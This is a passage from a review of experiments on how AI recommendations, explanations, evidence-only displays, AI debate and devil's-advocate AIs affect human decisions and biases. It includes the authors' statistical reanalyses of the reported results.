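When the candidates were about equally qualified, participants followed the recommendation 70% of the time. Someone indifferent between the two would have agreed with it half the time by chance, so the assistant seems to have changed perhaps one decision in five. Explanations made no significant difference. Of the 294 participants whose answers the researchers kept, only eight reported noticing any systematic bias. Others thought the assistant favored education, soft skills, or whichever candidate was on the left.

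Following the advice in a single case wasn't necessarily a mistake, because neither candidate was clearly better. The harm appeared only over many decisions, when candidates of the same gender kept being chosen. Explanations of single decisions were badly suited to revealing this pattern, even if they had been partly true. A truthful counterfactual would have been that the assistant would have chosen B if B had been a man, and participants might have reacted very differently to that.

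### Whether the bias outlasted the advice

Kuhl and Bush then compared people's choices before and after using the assistant, looking only at pairs whose total scores were equal. Participants who had seen no explanations shifted towards the gender the assistant had favoured. Those who had seen explanations shifted the other way, so people whose assistant had preferred men became more likely to choose women, and vice versa. The difference between the two groups' shifts was statistically significant (p = 0.003).

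In the first pattern, people went on making the AI's mistake after it had gone, which would mean that automation bias can last, at least for a few minutes. An earlier study by Vicente and Matute (2023) found something similar. The reversal surprised the researchers, who had predicted that people would move towards the assistant's bias. They suggest that the explanations made people react against the assistant, perhaps without realising it. Hardly anyone noticed the bias, though, so it is unclear what they would have been reacting against.

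Both findings rest on little data. Only 130 participants had seen pairs with equal scores both before and after using the assistant. The spread of the scores suggests that about one mixed pair in 12 was tied, so each person would have seen roughly one tied pair per phase. For many participants, the measured change in bias would therefore be the difference between one choice at the start and one at the end. Such choices vary a lot at random. The p-value suggests that chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but a repeat of the experiment with many more tied pairs would be far more convincing.

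The researchers also recruited the four groups one after another instead of randomly assigning people from a single pool. They balanced the groups by gender and ethnicity, but people who sign up at different times can differ in other ways. A group with an unbiased assistant would have shown how much people's choices shift without a push in either direction.

### Showing people that the AI is biased

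If explanations of single decisions hide a pattern, a designer can show the pattern directly. Daish and colleagues tested this with 48 online participants who decided whether to grant parole. Beside some of the AI's recommendations, a chart indicated how unfairly the AI treated black or white prisoners overall. The recommendations were right half the time, and a random number generator produced the charts, so they held no information that could improve a decision.

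The charts didn't change overall accuracy or significantly reduce agreement with the AI. But the gap in accuracy between participants' judgments of black and white prisoners became much smaller, and the researchers conclude that the charts made decisions fairer.

| | Alone | With AI advice | With AI advice and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
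| Agreement with the AI | – | 58.9% | 56.6% |
| Average gap in accuracy between black and white prisoners, in percentage points | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap expected by chance, in percentage points | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Chance may be a simpler explanation for the fall in the gap. The last row shows the average gap for an imaginary person who is right 60% of the time regardless of the prisoner's race. With only four prisoners of each race, such a person will often do better on one group by luck, and the researchers counted a gap in either direction as bias. With 16 of each, the luck largely evens out. The gap fell by about as much as we would expect if the participants had no racial bias and the charts had no effect.

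Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the study and concluded that the different numbers of decisions would not distort the results. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with this calculation. Giving participants the same number of decisions in each condition would have avoided the problem.

### People who avoid the explanation

In experiments reported in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans with the help of an AI that predicted the risk of default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised borrowers who were female or not white, participants were more likely to override the recommendation that would have maximised profit. Overriding a recommendation for this reason is different from catching a wrong prediction, since a lender can think a prediction unfair and still believe it.

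Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were keen to see the AI's predictions but tended to avoid the explanations. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, which describes an earlier version of the research, about 80% of participants chose to see the predictions and about 45% chose to see the explanations. In a version of the experiment that drew attention to fairness, participants with the repayment bonus were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than those whose pay didn't depend on the outcome.

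This difference faded when the explanations covered only financial matters or the borrowers' demographics were hidden. People therefore seem to have been avoiding information that might have made a profitable choice uncomfortable, not just saving themselves the effort of reading. This is close to confirmation bias, but they were protecting a choice they wanted to make and not necessarily a belief. It also helps explain why nearly everyone in the fact-checking experiment opened the evidence, since those participants had nothing to lose by finding out that the AI was wrong.

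Another of Chan's experiments removed the conflict between profit and fairness. The AI had rated a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to find out whether that was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent the two years earning a professional certificate.

This information should have made the explanation more valuable. If the AI had based its rating on the gap, participants now knew that the rating was probably too pessimistic. Otherwise, the rating might still be sound. Yet the amount they were willing to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when the experimenters took them through the logic step by step. People may therefore pass up an explanation just when they have information the AI lacks and could use it to catch a mistake.

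## Exploring the evidence without being given an answer

An explanation usually supports an answer that the AI has already given. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposed leaving out the answer. The AI would show the evidence for and against each option, and the person would decide.

Miller asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgment. Bluster always tells you what to decide and then justifies it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you evidence for and against it, but never an answer. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster. He argues that most AI advice resembles Bluster's, and calls AI that works like Prudence "evaluative AI".

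In his example, a doctor must decide which of seven conditions caused a mark on a patient's skin. The system narrows the seven to three without ranking them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the system lists the findings that support it, such as the mark's colour and occasional bleeding, and those that count against it, such as its asymmetric shape. The doctor can then do the same for the other two.

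Miller gives three reasons for this design. It lets people control which options they examine. It makes them less likely to fixate on one option, and he blames such fixation for both over-reliance and under-reliance. It also suits the way experts think, since they tend to narrow the options by intuition and then test what remains. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The trainees who did best quickly formed an idea and then looked for evidence against it.

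Without a recommendation, people have no answer to defer to, so automation bias should fall. The effect on confirmation bias is harder to predict, because someone with a favourite option can choose to examine only that one. As a safeguard, Miller has the system also show the evidence against that option. He recommends the approach for important, infrequent decisions. He concedes that it makes people work harder and that they may ignore the evidence just as they ignore explanations.

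### Five versions of a word puzzle

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested the idea on 290 British online participants. In each puzzle, participants saw 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. The puzzles contained misleading cues. A set might include "bass", "pike" and "perch" without fish being one of its themes. GPT-4 had produced the advice beforehand, and the researchers set the advice to be 70% accurate.

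Each participant worked with one of five versions:

- no AI
- a recommendation, in which the AI answered yes or no
- a recommendation with an explanation and signs of how uncertain the AI was
- a recommendation with a tool for exploring other interpretations of the words
- evidence alone, in which participants could explore the evidence and the uncertainty but the AI gave no answer

Everyone did ten training puzzles with feedback and ten test puzzles without it.

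### Separating skill from caution

Benk and Miller wanted to know how much evidence people required before saying yes. Accuracy alone doesn't show this, so they used two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people distinguish a signal from noise.

The hit rate, *H*, is how often someone says yes when the theme is present. The false alarm rate, *F*, is how often they say yes when it is absent. The function *Z* converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, so that a rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Then

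sensitivity: *d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −0.5 [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

Sensitivity measures how well a person distinguishes puzzles with the theme from puzzles without it. The criterion measures how much evidence they need before saying the theme is present. It is zero when they miss themes as often as they raise false alarms, and positive when they are more cautious and miss themes more often.

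| | *H* | *F* | *Z*(*H*) | *Z*(*F*) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More cautious person | 0.40 | 0.05 | −0.25 | −1.64 | 1.39 | 0.95 |
| Less cautious person | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0 | −1.41 | 1.41 | 0.70 |

The less cautious person finds more themes but also raises more false alarms. The two people have almost the same sensitivity, so they differ in caution rather than skill.

### What the recommendations changed

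The group without AI was very cautious, with a criterion of about 1.16. The table shows how the other groups differed from it, with intervals calculated from the reported standard errors.

| Version | Difference in criterion | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 | −0.31 to −0.07 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 | −0.46 to −0.22 |
| Recommendation and alternatives | −0.21 | −0.33 to −0.09 |
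| Evidence alone | −0.09 (p = .137) | −0.21 to 0.03 |

Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. Among the five versions, people were slowest with evidence alone (48.5 seconds per puzzle) and fastest with a bare recommendation (28.9 seconds).

Benk and Miller conclude that AI recommendations lower people's standard of evidence, while showing people only the evidence does not change it. They call this effect a "hidden bias" that does not show up in measures of accuracy. They are concerned about work such as forensic investigation, where a lower standard could lead to more false accusations.

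The criterion fell about as much with the tool as without it, so letting people explore alternatives did not undo the effect of a recommendation. If the result holds elsewhere, adding Miller's tools to an existing recommendation won't be enough to help people keep their own standard.

### Whether the lower standard was worse

A change in the criterion is a bias only if it moves people away from the best one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the standard formula for the best criterion, which depends on how common the signal is and what each error costs. When a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, it reduces to

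best *c* = ln(share of puzzles without the theme / share with it) / *d′*

If half of the puzzles contain the theme, the best criterion is zero, so all five groups were too cautious. With a sensitivity of 1.39, as in the example, a criterion of 1.16 would be best only if about one puzzle in six contained the theme, or if half did and a false alarm was five times as bad as a miss.

Benk and Miller do not state how often the theme was present. The next table shows why this matters by comparing the criterion of the group without AI with that of the group given a recommendation and an explanation, whose criterion moved furthest. The table again assumes a sensitivity of 1.39.

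| Share of puzzles with the theme | Correct answers at *c* = 1.16 | Correct answers at *c* = 0.82 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 89% |
| 20% | 84% | 84% |
| 50% | 64% | 69% |

If more than about a fifth of the puzzles contained the theme, the recommendation with an explanation moved people towards the best criterion. Accuracy was similar in all groups, but that doesn't rule this out. With about 58 people per group and ten test puzzles each, the difference in accuracy between two groups would have a standard error of nearly three percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of five.

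Participants who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, also lowered their criterion between training and test. Benk and Miller describe the recommendation as a moving anchor. But the training puzzles came with feedback, so people who had been missing many themes may have learned to say yes more often. In that case, the people without a recommendation, whose criterion stayed steady, would have failed to learn from the feedback.

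A yes from an adviser who is right 70% of the time is also evidence. If the words alone make a theme seem 40% likely, the AI's yes should raise that to 61% and its no should lower it to 22%. An unbiased person would therefore need less evidence from the words after a yes and more after a no. Very cautious people seldom say yes, so an AI that recommends yes more often than they do will tend to lower their measured criterion. Calculating the criterion separately for yes and no recommendations would show whether people had lowered their standard in general, though this would take many more puzzles per person. People who used the advice well should also have gained sensitivity, and there was no clear sign of that, which is a point in favour of Benk and Miller's reading.

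The case for showing evidence alone depends on a nonsignificant result, which doesn't show that the criterion stayed the same. The interval for evidence alone runs from −0.21 to 0.03, so it includes an effect as large as that of a recommendation without an explanation. Those two groups differ by 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.06 if they were of similar size, so the difference could be due to chance. Evidence alone differs clearly only from a recommendation with an explanation.

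Ten puzzles are also very few for measures of this kind, because many people will have a hit rate or false alarm rate of exactly 0 or 1, for which *Z* is infinite. The usual remedy, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes, is to add half a hit to the number of hits and one to the number of trials, and to do the same for false alarms. With five puzzles of each kind, someone who never said yes would then have a criterion of 1.38, the highest possible. With this correction, a group with a criterion of 1.16 would hardly ever say yes, and its criterion could fall much further than it could rise.

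Benk and Miller also report that expertise gave no protection, because people who knew more about such puzzles had higher sensitivity but a similar criterion. To show that experts are as susceptible as novices, they would need to compare how much a recommendation influenced each group. Their participants were also all laypeople.

### When the evidence comes from the model

In *Towards the New XAI*, an earlier study by Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), evidence without a recommendation improved decisions slightly. They asked 302 online participants to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong about half of the houses. One group saw its prediction and the evidence for it, another saw that evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices.

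| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Different answer when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between how likely people thought something was and what turned out to be true, so confidence improves the score only when people are right. People scored best when they saw evidence on all three prices, and they took no longer. They did badly when they saw only the evidence behind a hidden prediction, because they struggled to interpret it without knowing what it was evidence for.

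The advantage probably depends on how often the model is wrong. When the model was right, people decided correctly 6.6 percentage points less often with evidence on all three prices than with a prediction. When it was wrong, they chose its wrong price 20.6 points less often with the evidence, though they could still choose the other wrong price. Even if they never did, and these differences stayed the same, the prediction would lead to more correct decisions overall once the model was right more than about 76% of the time.

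People who saw no prediction still gave the model's wrong answer more than half of the time. Some would have done so without any help, and there was no group without AI to show how many. But the evidence also contained the model's opinion. For each feature of a house, the researchers calculated

weight of evidence = log (probability of the feature at this price / probability of it at the other prices)

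A positive number supports the price and a negative one counts against it. When the three prices are equally common, as they were in the model's training data, the model predicts the price with the highest total, so anyone who adds up the evidence can work out the recommendation they weren't shown. For one expensive house, all the numbers for a medium price were positive, and there was strong evidence against a high price. All 95 people in a follow-up that had them explain their choices chose medium for this house.

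Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, compared a similar approach with a group that had no AI and found no benefit. The 375 participants, in Germany, saw 20 facts about each of four people, such as their age and education, and estimated the probability that each person earned more than the median income. The version closest to Miller's proposal had two buttons, one for the evidence in favour and one for the evidence against.

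| | Brier score | Seconds per person |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence behind buttons | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in score were not significant, and the scores were noisy because each participant made four estimates. Still, there is no evidence that the buttons helped. Someone who always answered 50% would have scored 0.25. Only 57 of the 91 people with buttons opened evidence in every round, despite a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy.

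Those who did open it mostly clicked both buttons within a few seconds, which is some evidence that people don't look only for support. But they may not have thought harder about the case, because people can hand over some of their thinking to an AI even if it never gives an answer. When Kornowicz asked participants how they had decided, those without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 facts about the people, and those with buttons mentioned 1.6.

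### When the evidence comes from elsewhere

An AI can select sound quotations from websites and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked online participants to check sentences that a chatbot had written. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. The researchers varied how much of this each group saw. They focused on 280 sentences where the AI was least certain and was right only about 60% of the time.

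Participants who saw only the search results and quotations, not the AI's verdict, were right in 79.3% of the cases where that verdict was right, significantly more than the 71.3% for people without help. Where the verdict was wrong, they were right in 64.0% of cases, which was not significantly different from the 61.5% for people without help. Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised accuracy to about 86% when the AI was right, but made participants significantly less accurate than people without help when it was wrong.

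This experiment is the best support for withholding the answer, because it compares the same AI's evidence with and without its verdict and includes people who had no help. It also suggests a practical way to divide the work between the AI and people. When the AI's verdict was used wherever the AI was confident, and a majority vote of people with the evidence decided the rest, 91.3% of all the sentences were judged correctly, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

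When participants from the same pool later repeated the task with more practice, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, presumably because practised people could find good sources themselves. The full output, with verdict and confidence, now made participants less accurate.

Hiding the AI's verdict may be unnecessary if the evidence is easy to read and answers people's question. In a pilot of their fact-checking experiment, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true. People often read the documents and neglected the AI's verdict and explanation, so the researchers changed the question to whether to use the verdict.

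### Professionals with and without a recommendation

In two experiments, medical staff made better decisions with a recommendation than with the alternatives tested, although neither experiment tested Miller's full proposal. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians chose a combination of fluids and drugs to support blood pressure. Five experts had rated every possible combination. Each physician saw one kind of advice and decided one case without any.

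| | Best treatment chosen | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No AI | 47.1% | – |

Only the difference between the recommendation and the options to avoid was significant. The recommendation's advantage over no AI could be due to chance (p = .077), but the physicians clearly did much better than the poor advice they received. They chose exactly the recommended treatment in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% without AI, and this increase was about as large for poor advice as for good. When the advice was poor, they also tended to choose a treatment one step away from it, which was often the best one. A single wrong answer can apparently be a useful starting point if people can adjust it, which they can't do with a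 yes-or-no puzzle.

Physicians who saw several treatment options chose from them whether or not the options were good, much like the radiologists who saw a list of diagnoses. Some were frustrated that the AI proposed opposing treatments with similar confidence. None of the groups saw evidence for and against each treatment, as Miller proposed, so the result is stronger evidence against replacing one recommendation with several options than against his proposal.

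Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, came closer to separating information from advice. They asked 35 trauma specialists and trainees to decide under time pressure whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A display that organised the patient's information did not clearly improve decisions over no AI (odds ratio 1.26, confidence interval 0.79 to 1.98). The same display with recommendations did (1.80, 1.21 to 2.70), even though a quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

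The difference between the two displays was not statistically significant, and the recommendations can't explain all of it. The recommendations appeared only after a recorded description of the patient had finished, and in about a third of decisions participants had already moved on by then. Among answers that people settled on during the recording, while the displays were still identical, 64% were right for cases in the recommendation group and 55% for cases in the information-only group. Easier cases or luck probably account for some of the difference.

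Pilots gained more from help that arrived before they needed to decide. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) had 32 professional pilots choose where to divert a flight in an emergency. One version of their system recommended airports once the emergency began. Another only highlighted possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight. According to *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), the continuous hints led to less over-reliance than recommendations did, and pilots took about as long to decide. Pilots decided faster only when they had both hints and recommendations, because they already knew the situation when the recommendation arrived and could check it quickly.

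An AI that comments on a person's own plan is even closer to Miller's Prudence. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 21 people choose investment funds with two assistants. One recommended funds, while the other asked people to write out their reasoning and then inserted comments into it. The comments led to slightly better portfolios and fitted better with people's own thinking, but the recommendations took less effort and gave them more new ideas. Participants split evenly on which assistant they preferred overall.

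## Hearing one AI adviser or two that disagree

Most AI advisers argue for a single answer. Researchers call this arrangement consultancy. The AI makes its case, and the person may ask questions before deciding. In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and the person acts as judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone who checks one model's answer before accepting it is in the position of a consultancy judge.

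Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Debate could weaken both biases. The judge hears answers from two equally capable AIs, so there is no single recommendation to defer to. The judge also hears a well-made case against their own view, which someone with confirmation bias wouldn't look for.

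But in a debate, judges don't learn which answer the AI would choose itself. If it would be right nine times in ten, that choice is strong evidence. The false answer also gets as much time, and as skilled an advocate, as the true one. Judges who can't tell good arguments from bad ones will do no better than chance, and those who already favour one answer will have an AI supplying arguments for it.

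### Judges who disagreed about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared one AI adviser with two that disagree, using 68 American judges. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work.

The judges assessed claims that researchers had checked against journal articles, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. They first answered true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After three rounds of written exchange with GPT-4o, they answered again. In consultancy, the model argued for a randomly chosen answer, so it was wrong about half the time. In debates, two copies of the model took opposite sides, and judges could question either. The AIs cited sources, but the judges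 couldn't open them. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges' views | Arrangement | Right before | Right after | Average shift in confidence towards the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | One adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% | −12.6 |
| | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | +15.3 |
| Sceptical | One adviser | 59.3% | 64.3% | +6.9 |
| | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | +14.6 |
| All | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% | – |
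| | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | – |

Both groups moved towards the truth after debates. Mainstream judges ended 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with one adviser. Sceptics ended 4.7 points more accurate, but that advantage could be chance (p = 0.2). The difference between the two groups could also be chance (p = 0.13).

It is harder to tell whether anyone moved towards their own side, because the paper doesn't report which answer each side would have favoured on each claim. The two groups also started with nearly the same accuracy, so their general views seem to have had little effect on how many claims they got right. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether debate can overcome a belief that leads people to wrong answers.

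Confidence ratings were also more accurate after a debate than after hearing one adviser. Mainstream judges who stayed wrong became 20.0 points more confident after hearing one adviser and 9.9 points more confident after a debate. The Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with one adviser, which is worse than answering 50% every time. These scores treat the ratings as probabilities, but judges may not have used them quite that way. Some rated their confidence below 40, although anyone who thinks a true-or-false answer is less than 50% likely to be right should choose the other one.

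### Keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones

The reported percentages and session counts make it possible to separate judges who started out right from those who started out wrong.

| | One adviser arguing for the truth | One adviser arguing for the false answer | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first: share who stayed right | 90% | 49% | 85% |
| Wrong at first: share who changed to the right answer | 75% | 19% | 45% |
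| All judges: share right at the end | 84% | 37% | 70% |

Debate mainly helped people who were already right. With true and false advice combined, they gave up their answer 15% of the time after a debate and 31% of the time after hearing one adviser. Giving up a right answer after advice is called a negative consultation, and it is the usual measure of automation bias. People who started out wrong changed to the right answer about equally often in both arrangements (45% and 46%).

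Giving the false answer an equal hearing made mistaken judges less likely to correct themselves. After a debate, 45% switched to the right answer, compared with 75% when a single adviser argued for it. If judges kept responding as they did here, a single adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would lead to more right answers than debate.

When a consultant disagreed with them, judges switched to its side 60% of the time, although Rahman and colleagues suggest that judges often resisted the consultant. Judges showed some discernment, switching 75% of the time when the consultant was right and 51% when it was wrong.

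The comparison between consultancy and debate has a serious flaw, because the researchers didn't assign judges at random. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first. The researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more careful as a group and had more practice. Comparing the same 51 people in both arrangements would remove the effect of selection, but not of practice.

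The true side may also have had better sources. The researchers easily found reliable sources for it, but often had to search unreliable websites to support the false side. Debate might protect people less well against a falsehood that respectable sources support.

### A second test with human judges

In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues found a similar advantage for debate in a larger experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They analysed answers from 507 people about ten scientific and technical developments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments. Each person judged only one exchange, so no one could improve with practice.

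The researchers first asked a general question, such as whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then asked about a related detail, such as whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s (it had) or had only funded research into them. Someone who is wrong about the general question will tend to be wrong about the detail too, so this experiment tests the effect of a prior belief more directly.

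Among 92 people who read a debate, accuracy on the detail rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Among 80 who questioned a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more mistakes to correct. It finished only 8.9 points ahead, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But another 232 people also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with others. Including them gives a more reliable estimate, with accuracy among all 324 people rising from 48.5% to 58.6%.

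| | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up a right first answer | 44% (18 of 41) | 16% (25 of 157) |
| Corrected a wrong first answer | 41% (16 of 39) | 35% (58 of 167) |

As in the COVID-19 experiment, people who heard a debate were much less likely to give up a right answer than people who heard one adviser, but they didn't correct their mistakes more often, despite the paper's title. Some of the difference may have other causes, since the team ran the debate and single-adviser conditions as separate experiments, and the debate group earned more per hour (£16.93 on average, against £11.48).

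Debate narrowed the gap between people with correct and mistaken prior beliefs but did not close it. In the group of 92, those with a mistaken general belief went from 20% right to 44%, and those with a correct one went from 62% to 70%. Only 45 people started with a mistaken belief, and their gain was not significant on its own (p = .16). Few people have strong feelings about the topics tested, so a belief tied to someone's politics or identity might be harder to shift.

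Carro and colleagues think that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when judges have to revise a belief. This would help explain why earlier results were mixed. Debate beat consultancy when the AIs could draw on a text that the judge couldn't see, but it didn't consistently beat answering directly when judges had the same information as the debaters.

### What people do when they know the AI is usually right

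Both experiments had the single adviser argue for the wrong answer about half of the time. This allows a fair comparison of right and wrong advice, but it also means that always deferring to the adviser would give the right answer only about half of the time. In ordinary use, people know that a good AI is usually right, and this knowledge may bias them before they read its arguments.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight*, discuss experiments on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, which is the problem of scalable oversight. They argue that these experiments should account for the possibility that an arrangement may look successful because people answer what they know and defer to the AI on the rest. A person working this way with an AI can beat both the person and the AI working alone, even if the person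 never catches an error they couldn't have caught unaided. As AI improves and questions get harder, people will know fewer of the answers, and this strategy will turn into plain deference.

They found signs of this strategy in data from a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a chatbot did better than either alone. On factual questions, conversations that ended in a right answer were shorter (4.5 messages from the person, against 5.6), and people did best when they asked the chatbot nothing. This fits the strategy but doesn't prove it, because people probably talk longer about questions they find hard.

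In a small test with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues gave all participants a chatbot they could question and also gave half of them a one-round debate. Those with the debate got 73% of difficult two-choice questions right, compared with 69% for those with only the chatbot. The chatbot got 75% right on its own.

In the main experiment, 106 British freelancers were hired to answer 48 questions on surgery, two areas of law and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants estimated how likely each of two answers was to be correct, saw GPT-4's answer and revised their estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online before giving a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Its actual accuracy was 75%. Half of the participants also received GPT-4's suggestions for what to look up.

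The suggestions didn't help. Participants who had them got 73% right, and those without them got 74%. Experts later judged that, for the questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly, only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Both groups also became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after doing their research. Several participants said they took the AI to be right because they had found nothing to contradict it. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias. If they are right, people first adopted a belief because an AI stated it (automation bias), then gave too much weight to whatever seemed to fit it (confirmation bias).

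More evidence should, on average, lower an unbiased person's confidence in a wrong answer, so the increase is a warning sign. But GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 questions, and an ordinary search may mislead non-experts on those questions anyway. A group that researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer would have shown how much of the increase came from the AI.

The paper proposes several changes to such experiments:

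- Let the single adviser argue for the answer it considers right, instead of assigning it the wrong one half of the time.
- Check whether the arrangement beats simply accepting the AI's answer.
- Consider showing judges the AI's answer first, since in practice they will often know it or guess it.
- Test whether any benefit survives with harder questions and more capable models.

The first two changes could reverse the conclusion about debate. If a single adviser had been right 75% of the time and the judges in the COVID-19 experiment had responded to true and false arguments as before, they would have been right in about 72% of cases, compared with 70% after debates and 75% if they had accepted every answer. This calculation probably understates how often people would follow a single adviser, because people who knew its record would do so more. Even so, the result doesn't make deference a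 good form of supervision, because someone who accepts every answer catches no errors.

### AIs that object on purpose

In a more modest form of debate, the AI still gives its recommendation, and a second AI plays devil's advocate by arguing against it. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested this with 350 people in 120 groups of two or three, who predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. Members made their own predictions, saw an AI's, discussed the case in a chat and then made final predictions. The majority's final prediction became the group's decision.

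The researchers had left Black defendants with few previous offences out of the AI's training data. As a result, the AI was right about only 37.5% of such defendants in the experiment, compared with 62.5% of the others. GPT-3.5 played devil's advocate in four of the five versions of the task. It challenged either the AI's prediction or the majority's first view, and it either objected only at the start or kept replying during the discussion.

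Of the four versions of the devil's advocate, only the one that kept challenging the AI made groups significantly more accurate than having no devil's advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269), which is six or seven percentage points if groups were right about 60% of the time. With four versions tested, one result this close to the significance threshold could well be luck. None of the versions significantly reduced reliance on wrong advice, so there is little evidence that the objections helped groups spot the AI's errors.

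Groups whose devil's advocate kept challenging the AI talked longer, but their members rated their own performance lowest and thought less of their teammates' contributions. Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument was uncomfortable, even if useful. The devil's advocate, GPT-3.5, was also sometimes annoying because it repeated itself, and some participants decided to ignore it.

An adviser that always objects doesn't indicate whether the recommendation is wrong. Disagreement is more informative when each AI has reached its own answer. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 people advice from such AIs, each of which was right 70% of the time. People were more accurate with three AIs than with one, but five didn't improve accuracy further. When the AIs all or nearly all agreed, people relied on them too much, and a single dissenter reduced the pressure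 to conform. Wide disagreement confused people. The AIs were all trained on the same 500 cases, so their agreement was probably weaker evidence than it looked.

Objections can also make people reconsider work that has no right answer. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) had 45 design students improve a city website where residents report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, a third of the students reflected on their own and a third followed written advice on thinking about people with conflicting interests. For the other third, an AI agent bluntly raised objections from such people, for example that some older residents don't use smartphones.

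| Average per student, in the second draft | Reflection alone | Written advice | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| Ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| How far they reconsidered what makes a design effective (1 to 7) | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |

Students edited their designs more with the agent than with reflection alone, but not significantly more than with the written advice. Much of the benefit may therefore come from being asked to think about opposing interests. Nobody independently judged the designs, so it is unclear whether the extra edits improved them. Some students felt more confident because their ideas had been "tested" against the agent, but Han and Martelaro warn that made-up objections are no substitute for asking real residents.

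The students could also mark parts of their design as closed to further criticism. Eleven of the 15 who worked with the agent did so, in some cases to protect their plan to use a chatbot or other AI.

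## Deciding first, the effort of correcting, and pay for accuracy

A devil's advocate gives people an extra argument to weigh. Designers can also leave the advice as it is and change when people see it, how much work it takes to correct it, or what people gain by being right.

### Making people think before they see the advice

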